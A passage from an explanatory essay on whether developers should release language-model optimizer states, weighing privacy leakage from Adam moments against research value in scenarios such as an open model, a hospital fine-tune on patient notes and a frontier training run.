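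Overwriting the old values with gradients from public text would work least well for rare words, which are the most likely to identify someone. If the name of an unusual disease appears in the private records but not in the public text, the public gradients for its embedding row are all zero (unless the model's input and output embeddings are tied). The old values in that row shrink, but nothing is added to them, so an attacker could read them without subtracting anything.

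A simpler method avoids both problems. The developer can reset the moments and the step counter to zero, then run about 100 steps on public text at a learning rate of zero. The new moments contain no private gradients. They depend only on the weights and the public text, so if the weights are already public, the file reveals nothing a recipient couldn't compute. For the same reason, its only benefit to recipients is convenience. Clearing also works for the original Shampoo, whose matrices never decay and so can't be cleaned by overwriting.

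Clearing the moments doesn't affect the master weights, which hold more detail about the private fine-tune than the 16-bit weights do. The developer should leave the master weights out of the release or include them in its privacy tests.

### An open model trained on public text

For a model like OLMo or Pythia, the developer should publish the optimizer states, because researchers gain from them and the moments expose little that isn't already public. Public text does contain personal information, but that information is much easier to find by searching the dataset than by attacking the moments.

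Before uploading optimizer states, the developer should remove any master weights from before safety training and store the files in formats that can't run code. If training finished on licensed or confidential documents, the developer could publish the state from just before that stage.

### A small model fine-tuned on medical records

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 patient notes for one pass, in batches of 32. With a $\beta_2$ of 0.999, the second moment reflects every note, and its embedding rows could reveal which drugs and diagnoses appear in the notes. This optimizer state meets all the conditions that make one risky, and publishing it would have almost no benefit.

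The hospital should not release the moments. It should also test the weights before publishing them, because they come from the same notes and could fail the European anonymity test by themselves. The moments would help with part of this testing. The hospital knows which notes it used, so its staff could measure how well a dot product with $m$ separates those notes from other patients' notes. Nobody has yet published a direct experiment of this kind, and the hospital could report the results without releasing the file. Afterwards, it should delete the optimizer state, including any backups and any copy the training program uploaded automatically.

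A hospital that wants to continue training another hospital's model can start with a fresh optimizer. Using low-rank adapters would reduce the exposure, but not enough to justify publishing the adapters' optimizer moments, because membership inference could still be possible.

### An unreleased frontier run

A company in the middle of its largest training run should restrict access to the full training state, whatever the optimizer's moment estimates might reveal, because that state contains the model's weights.

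A laboratory can reduce the risk by keeping fewer optimizer states. If it saved a trillion-parameter run every three hours for 90 days, it would accumulate 720 states and about 10,000 TB of files. It needs only the last few to recover from a crash, and perhaps one a week for research. Deleting the others would leave an intruder with less to steal and save a great deal of storage.

The files also need protection against tampering. The training program can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each optimizer state when saving it, store the fingerprint on a separate system, and check the file against it before resuming. This would catch an insider who altered the moments in storage, but not one who had altered the training program itself.

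Once a laboratory has released a model's weights, it no longer needs to protect the optimizer's moments to keep the model secret. It still has good reason to keep the moments private if the last stage of training used customers' conversations or licensed books. If that stage used public text and the laboratory is willing to disclose its training settings, it can publish the final optimizer state or offer it to researchers who ask.
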